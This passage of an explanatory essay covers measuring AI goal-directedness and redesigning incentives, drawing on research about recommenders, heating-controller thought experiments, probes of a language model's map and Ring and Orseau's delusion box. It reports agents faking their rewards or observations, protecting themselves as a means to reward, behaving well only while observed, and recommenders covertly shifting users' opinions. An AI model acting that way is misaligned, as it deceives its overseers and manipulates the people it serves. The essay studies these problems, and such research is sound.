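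To calculate it, one chooses a possible utility function $U$ and considers every level of success that a system could have at maximising it. For each level, one finds the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at pursuing it. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

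$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m} \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of predictions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. For a single decision, each prediction gives option $d$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, \mathrm{Pa}_D])$. When $\beta$ is 0, the system chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best option more reliably.

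In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction, with $\beta = \log 2$, also gives this a probability of 0.8. The average log probability it gives the mouse's choice is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

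A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. With that change, and with the penalties included in each utility function, the heating controllers' behaviour gets these scores:

| Sensor | Behaviour | Score for the room controller's utility | Score for the reading controller's utility |
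|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | Heats the room | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Within reach | Heats the room | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Within reach | Warms the sensor | −1.10 | 1.10 |

When the sensor is out of reach, both utility functions predict the behaviour perfectly. When it is within reach, each controller has three options, so the highest possible score rises to 1.10, and only one of the two functions predicts that controller's choice well.

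Often nobody has a particular utility function in mind. For these cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of variables $T$ and take the highest score over all the utility functions defined on them:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) = \max_{U:\,\mathrm{dom}(T)\to\mathbb{R}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

If $T$ is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions to try: one that assigns a higher value to getting the cheese, one that assigns a higher value to not getting it, and one that assigns both outcomes the same value.

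The function that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for crossing a windy grid to a goal region without going over a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 36. The true reward's score fell because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a policy is optimising for it. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did.

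### Variables between the decision and the target

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a set of variables blocks every path between a decision and a supposed target, the decision scores at least as high on those variables as on the target. For example, an agent whose behaviour shows that it is aiming at some outcome next week will also seem to be aiming at the state of the world tomorrow through which it has to bring that outcome about. The decision may score lower on variables that block only some of the paths.

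When the controller cannot act on the sensor directly, it can change the reading only by changing the room. The room therefore scores at least as high as the reading, even for the reading controller. Suppose the sensor cannot show more than 20 degrees, and the controller can do nothing, heat the room to 20, or use more energy to heat it to 25. The reading controller heats the room to 20, because that takes the least energy to get a reading of 20. Only one of the three options produces a room at 20, so a preference about the room predicts the choice perfectly and scores 1.10. Two options produce a reading of 20, so a preference about the reading does no better than a guess between them and scores 0.41. The measure favours the room, although the controller heats it only to change the reading.

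So a higher score for the room is not evidence that the room is the system's final goal. The room may score higher just because it is closer to the action and carries more information about it. The action is closer still, and any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a goal defined on its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would teach us little.

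The theorem does not apply if something else connects the action with the reading. Suppose that in half of all houses the sensor reads 10 degrees too high, and that every room starts at 10 degrees. The controller receives a reading of 10 or 20, then either heats the room by 10 degrees or leaves the heating off. If its target is a reading of 20, it heats only in the houses with accurate sensors. A preference for readings of 20 predicts every choice, so the reading scores 0.69. Heating has the same effect on the room in both kinds of house, yet the controller heats in only half of them. No preference about the room therefore predicts its choices better than a coin toss, and the room scores 0.

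This result rules out the room as the target. But a controller that heated in every house would score 0.69 for both variables, because a preference for the highest possible reading and a preference for a warm room would explain its behaviour equally well.

### From one environment to another

Even an observer who knows how much utility an agent gets may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent chooses the best decision according to its internal causal model, which correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility. Bellot et al. call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one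 decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two-fifths of the patients have good blood pressure. For them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Suppose a hospital then uses the AI for patients who all have good blood pressure because they take a second drug. Treatment 1 would be better for these patients, but the AI might not choose it.

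But the data don't show how the other three-fifths would respond if their blood pressure improved. In one causal model that fits all the data, treatment 1 would now work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In another, treatment 1 would work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The AI could have either model. The observer can work out only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and so cannot rule out either treatment.

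The general condition is simplest when the agent observes nothing before it decides. Let $z$ be the value at which the new environment fixes some variable, and let the utility $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when there is another decision $d$ for which

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z] > P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side gives the worst case for $d$, where it brings no utility in every case where the variable did not have the value $z$ in the original environment. The right side gives the best case for $d^*$, where it brings a utility of 1 in all such cases. If $z$ was common in the original environment, there are few such cases and the observer can rule out more.

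In this framework, utility is another variable in the agent's model, so an observer may not know what it depends on. Suppose the observer has watched a heating controller both heat and not heat in a house with a working sensor, and then moves it to a house where the sensor is stuck at 20. In the old house, heating always led to a reading of 20 and a utility of 0.7. Doing nothing never led to a reading of 20, so the utility of doing nothing in the new house could be anything from 0 to 1, and the observer cannot rule out either action. A controller that targets the room's temperature would heat, while one that targets the sensor's reading would do nothing and get a utility of 1.

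### Looking inside a language model

If an agent's behaviour does not determine which model of the world it has, one can look for the model inside the agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent capable of a sufficiently wide range of tasks must encode a model of its environment in its policy. The proof does not show how the agent uses that model, and it covers only fully observable environments, so it leaves open what an agent must learn about hidden states.

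Examining a system's internals could also help when the system behaves well only because doing so is useful to it. A controller that targets its sensor's reading, and expects its owner to replace it for warming the sensor, might heat the room while the owner is watching. The adaptation test is vulnerable to this because the system must know what the experimenter has changed.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids came in five sizes and six wall densities. On average, 97.3 per cent of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start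 and the goal, made no significant difference.

Some of their grids amount to an adaptation test. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. The key was therefore mostly a means to the goal. The agent adapted without retraining, so a trained network can pass this kind of test if its input describes the change.

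But the useless key still had some influence on the agent, since 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained *probes*, small classifiers used to look for information in a network's internal activity, to work out what the model represented in each square. On 11-by-11 grids, the best probe classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. Its maps were blurred, but on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. They were less reliable for walls.

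The researchers used these maps to test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so many mistakes would count as right even on a randomly wrong map. The real grid also accounted for more of the agent's moves than the decoded map did in all but one of the conditions they report.

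It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information that the probes found. One test replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when it was done in every layer at once. Replacing the activity in single layers, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The paper describes the causal link as an open question.

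Examining the agent's internals therefore did not establish its goal. An internal map that includes the goal square does not show that the agent is trying to reach it, since a system trying to avoid the square would need the same map. The experiment also had no equivalent of a faulty sensor, because the agent always received a complete and correct map of the grid. Arghal and colleagues tried a version with most of the grid hidden, but the model kept retracing its steps and walking into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps, so they left partly hidden grids for later work.

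Still, a probe could help distinguish a reading controller from a room controller that warms its sensor because it falsely believes this warms the room. If the probe showed that the controller still represented the room as being at 10 degrees, and if changing that representation changed its actions, the false belief would be an unlikely explanation.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and different accounts of the system's goals can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions.

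MacDermott and colleagues give some examples in which a goal makes no difference to behaviour. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole may also move at random. Their measure gives 0 in such cases, provided that the model assigns every move the same utility. That seems right if the score measures evidence, and they note that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goals. As with the cat at the empty mousehole, we can find out more by changing the situation, for instance by putting cheese in the grid.

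Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or save it for later. One can always add another distinction, so no set of experiments will specify a goal completely. But each distinction they mention suggests an experiment, such as offering the mouse a different food. An experimenter can test whether a controller targets the room or the reading by separating those two, without completely describing its goal.

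Another of their objections concerns two mice that each try to anticipate the other's actions. The number of strategies grows exponentially, so the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of systems that interact with people or with each other. It doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

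Rajcic and Søgaard object to the idea of finding goals inside a system because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence about goals in general. The networks only sorted data points, and a researcher could presumably have told the two groups apart by giving them some data to sort. The probes also had to work from the raw weights of many different networks, which is harder than reading the activity of a single network, as Arghal and colleagues did. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of probe they used might explain the failure.

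The claim that a goal need not be fully present inside the system is easier to defend. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. A perfect probe would then find "yellow", leaving open whether the mouse's goal was yellow things or cheese. If the mouse ran to a yellow block of wood, it could either want yellow things or have mistaken the wood for cheese. Seeing whether it kept going back after discovering that it couldn't eat the wood would help distinguish the two.

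Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both accept that the scores depend on the variables someone chooses. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but once that is settled, the speed is a matter of fact. Likewise, once an experimenter has decided to compare the room's temperature with the sensor's reading, the experimenter's point of view doesn't affect whether the controller keeps heating after someone disconnects the sensor. Two accounts of the controller's goal can be equally good in a house where the sensor always works, and one of them can fail in a house where it doesn't.

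Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers can keep using these measures if they state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the goals are. That would be useful, but it could distinguish the two controllers only if the simulation made the reading differ from the room's actual temperature.

Their conclusion seems right for systems that have no settled response to the change, such as the controller whose model has a single variable for temperature. If an experimenter lets the controller learn what the sensor does, it may then pursue either the room's temperature or the sensor's reading, but the experiment might have created that target rather than revealed an existing one.

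## Changing a variable without an incentive to control it

If a system is influencing something it should leave alone, engineers can try to redesign it so that it no longer gains anything from that influence. Researchers often test this idea on recommender systems, like the earlier one that could get more clicks by polarising its users. Engineers can remove the incentive to change users' opinions, at least in a model, but the recommender may still change them.

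### Two rounds with a recommender

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post in each of two rounds. At first, the user clicks on sport with probability 0.6 and on politics with probability 0.4. Seeing a politics post raises the probability of a click on the next politics post to 1.0, while seeing a sport post raises the probability for the next sport post to 0.7. Neither kind of post affects the user's liking for the other. The recommender can predict this, and it chooses both posts at the start.

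| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Politics twice | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Sport twice | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| One of each | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A recommender that gets a point for each click shows politics twice. It loses 0.2 clicks in the first round compared with showing sport, but gains 0.3 in the second. The change in the user's opinions is a means to those extra clicks.

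Carey and colleagues proposed scoring such a system on the clicks the user would have made with their original opinions, as in the last column. The recommender then shows sport twice, because this scores 1.2 and the best alternative scores 1.0. To estimate these scores, they suggested a prediction model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data from users who were each shown a single post. A model trained on single posts would learn the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, but its training data would not include clicks made after a politics post had changed the user's opinions.

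The redesigned recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions, because they no longer affect its score. It still raises the probability that the user clicks on sport from 0.6 to 0.7. This is a side effect, since the recommender would have shown the same posts even if they had not changed the user's tastes.

The side effect can be much larger. Suppose everything else stays the same, but the user starts with the opposite tastes, clicking on politics with probability 0.6 and on sport with probability 0.4. The redesigned recommender now shows politics twice, for a score of 1.2, and the user ends up clicking on every politics post. A recommender scored on actual clicks would have made the same choice. Carey (2024) describes this possibility in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, noting that the most persuasive videos may be the ones a user already prefers to click on.

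Carey introduces the term *impact incentive* for such cases. A system has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. A causal diagram allows this whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even by separate routes. Separate routes would not be enough for an instrumental control incentive. Compared with a baseline that leaves tastes alone, the redesigned recommender has an impact of 0.1 on the sport fan and 0.4 on the politics fan. It gains nothing from either impact, so the word "incentive" is slightly misleading.

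### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the redesign into a general method. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberately acting on it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs are an example, because people disagree about which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and it may be wrong for a company to decide.

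A state can also be subtle for other reasons. The law may forbid traders from deliberately influencing an asset's price, even if someone could clearly specify the reward for doing so. If the delicate state is the program that calculates the reward, a penalty for altering it may not work, because the altered program might not impose the penalty.

The method scores an action by the effects that reach the utility without passing through the delicate state. Let $Z$ be the delicate state, $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy for later decisions. The *path-specific objective* is then, up to a constant,

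$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

This is the utility that would result if the system took action $a$ but the delicate state had the values it would have had under $\bar a$. In the two-round example, $Z$ is the user's opinions. If the default leaves them unchanged, the formula gives the scores in the last column.

The same method works on the heating controller that targets its sensor's reading. Suppose an engineer treats any warming of the sensor by something other than the room's air as delicate, and calculates the score as if the controller had no effect on that warming. Warming the sensor directly then scores −0.1 and heating the room scores 0.7, so the controller heats the room even though it can warm the sensor directly.

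Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that gets more points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long footpath gets it there late, for 1 point. The short one is worth 10 points, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path, and collects the 10 points. The redesigned agent calculates its rewards as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. By that calculation the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. A penalty of 11 points for barging would also have worked here, but Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

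The redesigned agent has no incentive to control whether the person is in the river. It takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason, or if it has just knocked the person in through a random action. Similarly, the redesigned heating controller will not warm its own sensor, but it will leave the room cold if a lamp has already warmed the sensor to 20 degrees.

The method requires an estimate of what the delicate state would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that the designers trust, applying a rule for how the state usually changes, or keeping the state at its present value. The estimate must not depend on what the system does, or the incentive will return. Over more than one time step, experiments alone cannot measure these path-specific effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. For example, nobody can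 observe how a user who has seen a politics post would have clicked if the post had affected everything except their opinions.

### Stability under unaimed influence

If the long footpath were so narrow that anyone walking along it would knock the person into the river, the redesigned agent would still take it. Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as robust against action not aimed at it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

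They compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring people to type a full command before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password helps with both. Path-specific objectives suit states that only a deliberate attempt would harm.

They studied an unstable state in a recommender experiment, using a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose articles and get a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. From time to time, the networks with the best scores replace the worst, which favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

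Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the networks could legitimately try to increase. They recalculated the scores used for replacement as if preferences had stayed at their initial values, followed a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations. All three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little effect on accuracy, and the third did slightly better. None had much effect on how loyalty developed. The recalculation added less than 15 per cent to training time.

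But the simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly, so a recommender could not serve its users well without changing their preferences.

Krueger and colleagues had also tried moving the networks to different groups of users, so that each network would benefit less from the changes it had caused. In the newer experiment, this remedy slowed the drift in preferences at first. But it also made the networks more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted more than they did without it. Weakening an incentive can therefore increase a side effect.

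Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and many others are trying to influence them. They admit that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. Evidence from real platforms gives some reason to doubt it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. Users may provide some stability themselves by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, as modeled in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), but they can do this only if they notice what is happening.

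If a state is unstable, limiting how much a system can change it may work better than removing the incentive to control it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, in a single step and in total, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. In the two-round example, limiting the change in click probabilities to 0.3 per round would rule out showing politics to either user, whatever the recommender's reason for showing it. But a recommender scored on actual clicks would still have an incentive to change people as far as the limit allowed.

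Both approaches depend on the choice of baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without any manipulation, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every change from a person's original opinions as harm. The alternative is to ask how the person would have changed without the recommender, but "without the recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all.

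Even the original click rates may be a poor guide to what someone wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural signals correlate poorly with people's second-order desires (desires about what to desire). Someone who clicks on sport 60 per cent of the time may wish they clicked on it less, but the redesigned recommender would keep showing them sport.

### When another variable carries the same information

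So far, we have assumed that the redesigned recommender can predict exactly what the user would do if their opinions had not changed. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a system may be unable to learn this, and that the redesign can then fail to remove the manipulation.

In one example, the operator of a mobile game wants players to buy expensive items. The system matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries such an item. The new player loses, concludes that the item was the reason, and buys one. To stop this, the designers score the system on what the player would have bought with their original ranking of the items.

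In the first version, the items are a plain sword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The new player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, but only the flashy sword changes the player's ranking. Under the original ranking, the system predicts that the player will buy the plain sword in either case, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy one.

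In the second version, the expensive item is a mace, which players use differently from a sword. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and also starts learning how to use one. The system now has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but kept their original ranking. Its data include no such player, and they are equally consistent with rankings determining purchases and with knowledge determining them. If the system assumes that knowledge determines purchases, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching players against opponents with maces.

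More data might include a few players with the missing combination, but they could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then treat every player as if they were that artist.

The same thing can happen in the two-round example. Suppose politics posts both teach the user who the politicians are and make the user keener on politics, and sport posts do the same for athletes and sport, but only the change in taste affects clicks. If the recommender attributes the later clicks to knowledge, it will predict 1.4 clicks from showing politics twice and 1.3 from showing sport twice, even with the original opinions put back. So it will show politics, as it did before the redesign.

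One could also restore the user's original knowledge. A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post showed how to do this in the game, but noted that doing so for more and more variables would gradually destroy the system's ability to choose sensibly. Picking opponents at random would be simpler.

One of the criticised paper's authors replied to Armstrong and Gorman that a system without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect. The word "instrumental" had been added to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

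Each reply is right about a different case. When the redesigned recommender predicts correctly and shows sport, the change in the user is only a side effect. If sport posts stopped affecting people's tastes, the recommender would still show the same posts, even after being retrained on new data.

By contrast, the recommender that relies on knowledge models teaching the user about politicians as a means to more clicks, and the change in opinions as contributing nothing. It therefore does not intend to change opinions, by the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues apply to an agent's own model. But if politics posts still taught users about politicians and no longer changed their opinions, users would click on a second politics post with a probability of only 0.4. After retraining, the recommender would predict 0.8 clicks from showing politics twice and would switch to sport. By the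 adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, the recommender and its training process together therefore target the user's opinions indirectly, although the finished recommender does not.

Shared information alone does not show which of these is happening. The opinions of the user who already prefers politics also vary with the recommender's score, because the posts affect both. But that recommender would keep showing politics posts even if they stopped changing anyone's opinions.

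### Whether manipulation requires intention

Some of these recommenders change people's opinions without intending to. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The phrase "to achieve a goal" could refer to an intention or only to a function, and philosophers disagree about which one manipulation requires.

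Carroll and colleagues quote Susser and others, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The best reason to require intention is to exclude accidents. A system that tries random actions while it learns may by chance do something covert and harmful that would also raise its score. If it never does so again, calling it manipulative seems wrong. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean a process of reasoning or planning about how behaviour affects an objective, so requiring intent does not imply that a machine has a mind.

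A system can intend to influence people without manipulating them. For example, one that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it changes what its students believe, and students can consent to this. This is why many definitions also require manipulation to be covert or harmful.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, argues that manipulation does not require intention at all. In its hypothetical example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that interest people. One pairing it finds, extremist propaganda with advertisements for guns, holds the attention even of people whom the propaganda disgusts. It is tempting to say that something has manipulated the viewers, even though the engineer never meant this to happen and the algorithm seems to have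 no intentions.

Pepp and colleagues explain why it would be too broad to define manipulation instead by its effect, as influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching, but the stranger doesn't look the way he does because of the effect on Daniel.

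Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also replaces intention with function, but he defines manipulation partly by an aim that manipulators lack. On his *indifference view*, influence is manipulative when it has a particular goal and the aim of showing people reasons does not explain the choice of method. A politician who offers voters sound arguments only because she thinks arguments will win the election may be manipulating them. An account that defines manipulation as bypassing reason would have trouble counting her as a manipulator, since her arguments appeal to the voters' reason. Klenk's main example of a manipulative machine is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, whose choices do not depend on whether a video gives anyone a reason to watch it.

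Klenk also argues that his view handles fraudsters better than an intention-based view, because a fraudster wants money and doesn't really care about deceiving anyone. This is less convincing, because the deception is a means to the money, and Bentham's classification already counts means as intended.

We can compare the views by applying them to the user who starts out preferring sport, if we assume that the posts change the user's tastes covertly and without engaging their reason. The relevant intention here is to change the user's opinions.

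| Recommender | Shows | Intention-based view | Intention-free view | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on actual clicks | Politics | Manipulates | Manipulates | Manipulates |
| Scored by original opinions, with correct predictions | Sport | Does not | Does not | Manipulates |
| Scored by original opinions, but relies on knowledge | Politics | Does not | Manipulates | Manipulates |

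Klenk's view applies to all three because none of them chooses posts in order to show the user reasons. He acknowledges that a key challenge is to keep the category from being too broad. A recommender that shows sports posts to sports fans seems a poor example of a manipulator, even if it makes them slightly keener on sports.

The third recommender is the hardest to classify. It leaves the user in the same state as the first does, and it learned to show politics posts because of their effect on opinions. When judging whether the company should have taken more care, it seems right to group the two together, as the intention-free view does. But an engineer who wants to fix them needs to know how they differ. If the third recommender correctly predicted what people with unchanged opinions would click on, it would switch to sport, while the first would go on showing politics even then.

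## Goals defined over hidden states

An engineer could give a controller a goal about the room instead of removing its incentive to warm its sensor. The room controller already has such a goal, but only because we stipulated that its scoring rule uses the room's temperature. A real controller never receives that temperature and gets all its information about the house from readings, so it may seem able to have only goals about readings.

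### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents with various goals would do if they could fake their own observations. They imagine a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. If the environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

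$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box initially leaves everything unchanged. A controller that can warm its own sensor has a crude version of it.

The four agents in the paper are idealised learners with unlimited computing power and different utility functions. Each considers every computable environment that fits its history of actions and observations, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

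The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and tries to get as much reward as possible. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. The expected reward is at least $P$ if the agent tries the box, and at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$ if it ignores the box, since rewards might always be 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box if $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$. For example, if it expects half the maximum reward without using the box, it will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

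The *goal-seeking agent* gets one point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that point. It programs the box to output the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes five, the box is the better choice when $P$ is above 1/8. The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict.

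The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability it originally gave to its history $h$, so it seeks observations that it did not expect. The box doesn't help with this, because the agent already knows what program it gave the box. It learns nothing from the output about the world beyond the box, and it loses the real observations that the output replaces. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

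The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on its history of observations, as the other agents' utilities do. It avoids the delusion box because made-up data cannot give it the knowledge it seeks, and few other goals have that property. A heating controller with the same utility function would not tamper with its sensor, but it would run the heater in whatever way taught it most about the house. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. However, an owner who wants the agent to do anything besides learn seems to give up a lot to keep it from falsifying its observations.

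An agent that fakes its rewards still has reasons to act on the world. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's program, they found that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy was the same as that of an agent whose only aim was to survive. The faked rewards last only as long as the program does, so the agent would protect itself as a means to its rewards, much as the reading controller heats the room when it has no easier way to raise the reading.

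### Scoring a model of the world

One possible remedy is to define utility over an agent's whole history rather than just its latest observation. A forum post, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, objects that such a function still takes as input only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside the agent.

But the history also contains the agent's actions, and these can reveal a faked reading. If a controller has just warmed its sensor, the history records this, and a scoring rule could give no point for the reading that follows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* generalises this. If some fixed policy reliably does the intended task, there is a reward function on histories that rewards only agents that follow this policy. However, anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly. A more useful function would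 recognise a warm room however the controller had warmed it.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed leaving this recognition to the agent. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. In his version it chooses the most probable model $q_0$, given its history $h$ and a prior $\rho$ that favours simple models:

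$$q_0 = \operatorname*{argmax}_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The history rarely settles what the hidden states $z$ have been, so the agent averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Suppose a heating controller's model gives an unheated room a 0.05 probability of being at 20 degrees. If the controller runs the heater and the reading rises to 20, the probability that the room is at 20 might rise to 0.98. If a room at 20 is worth 1 point, this history has a utility of 0.98 before costs. If the controller warms the sensor instead, the warmed sensor explains the high reading, so the probability and the utility both stay at 0.05. The readings are the same in both histories, so the controller can tell the histories apart only because its model also takes account of its actions.

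Hibbard got the idea from his own experience. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. A film on television might show him disasters without changing his view of how the dogs were doing, because he knew films were make-believe. He supports the proposal with two worked examples and admits that he has no proof that any broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves.

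### Which function judges a plan

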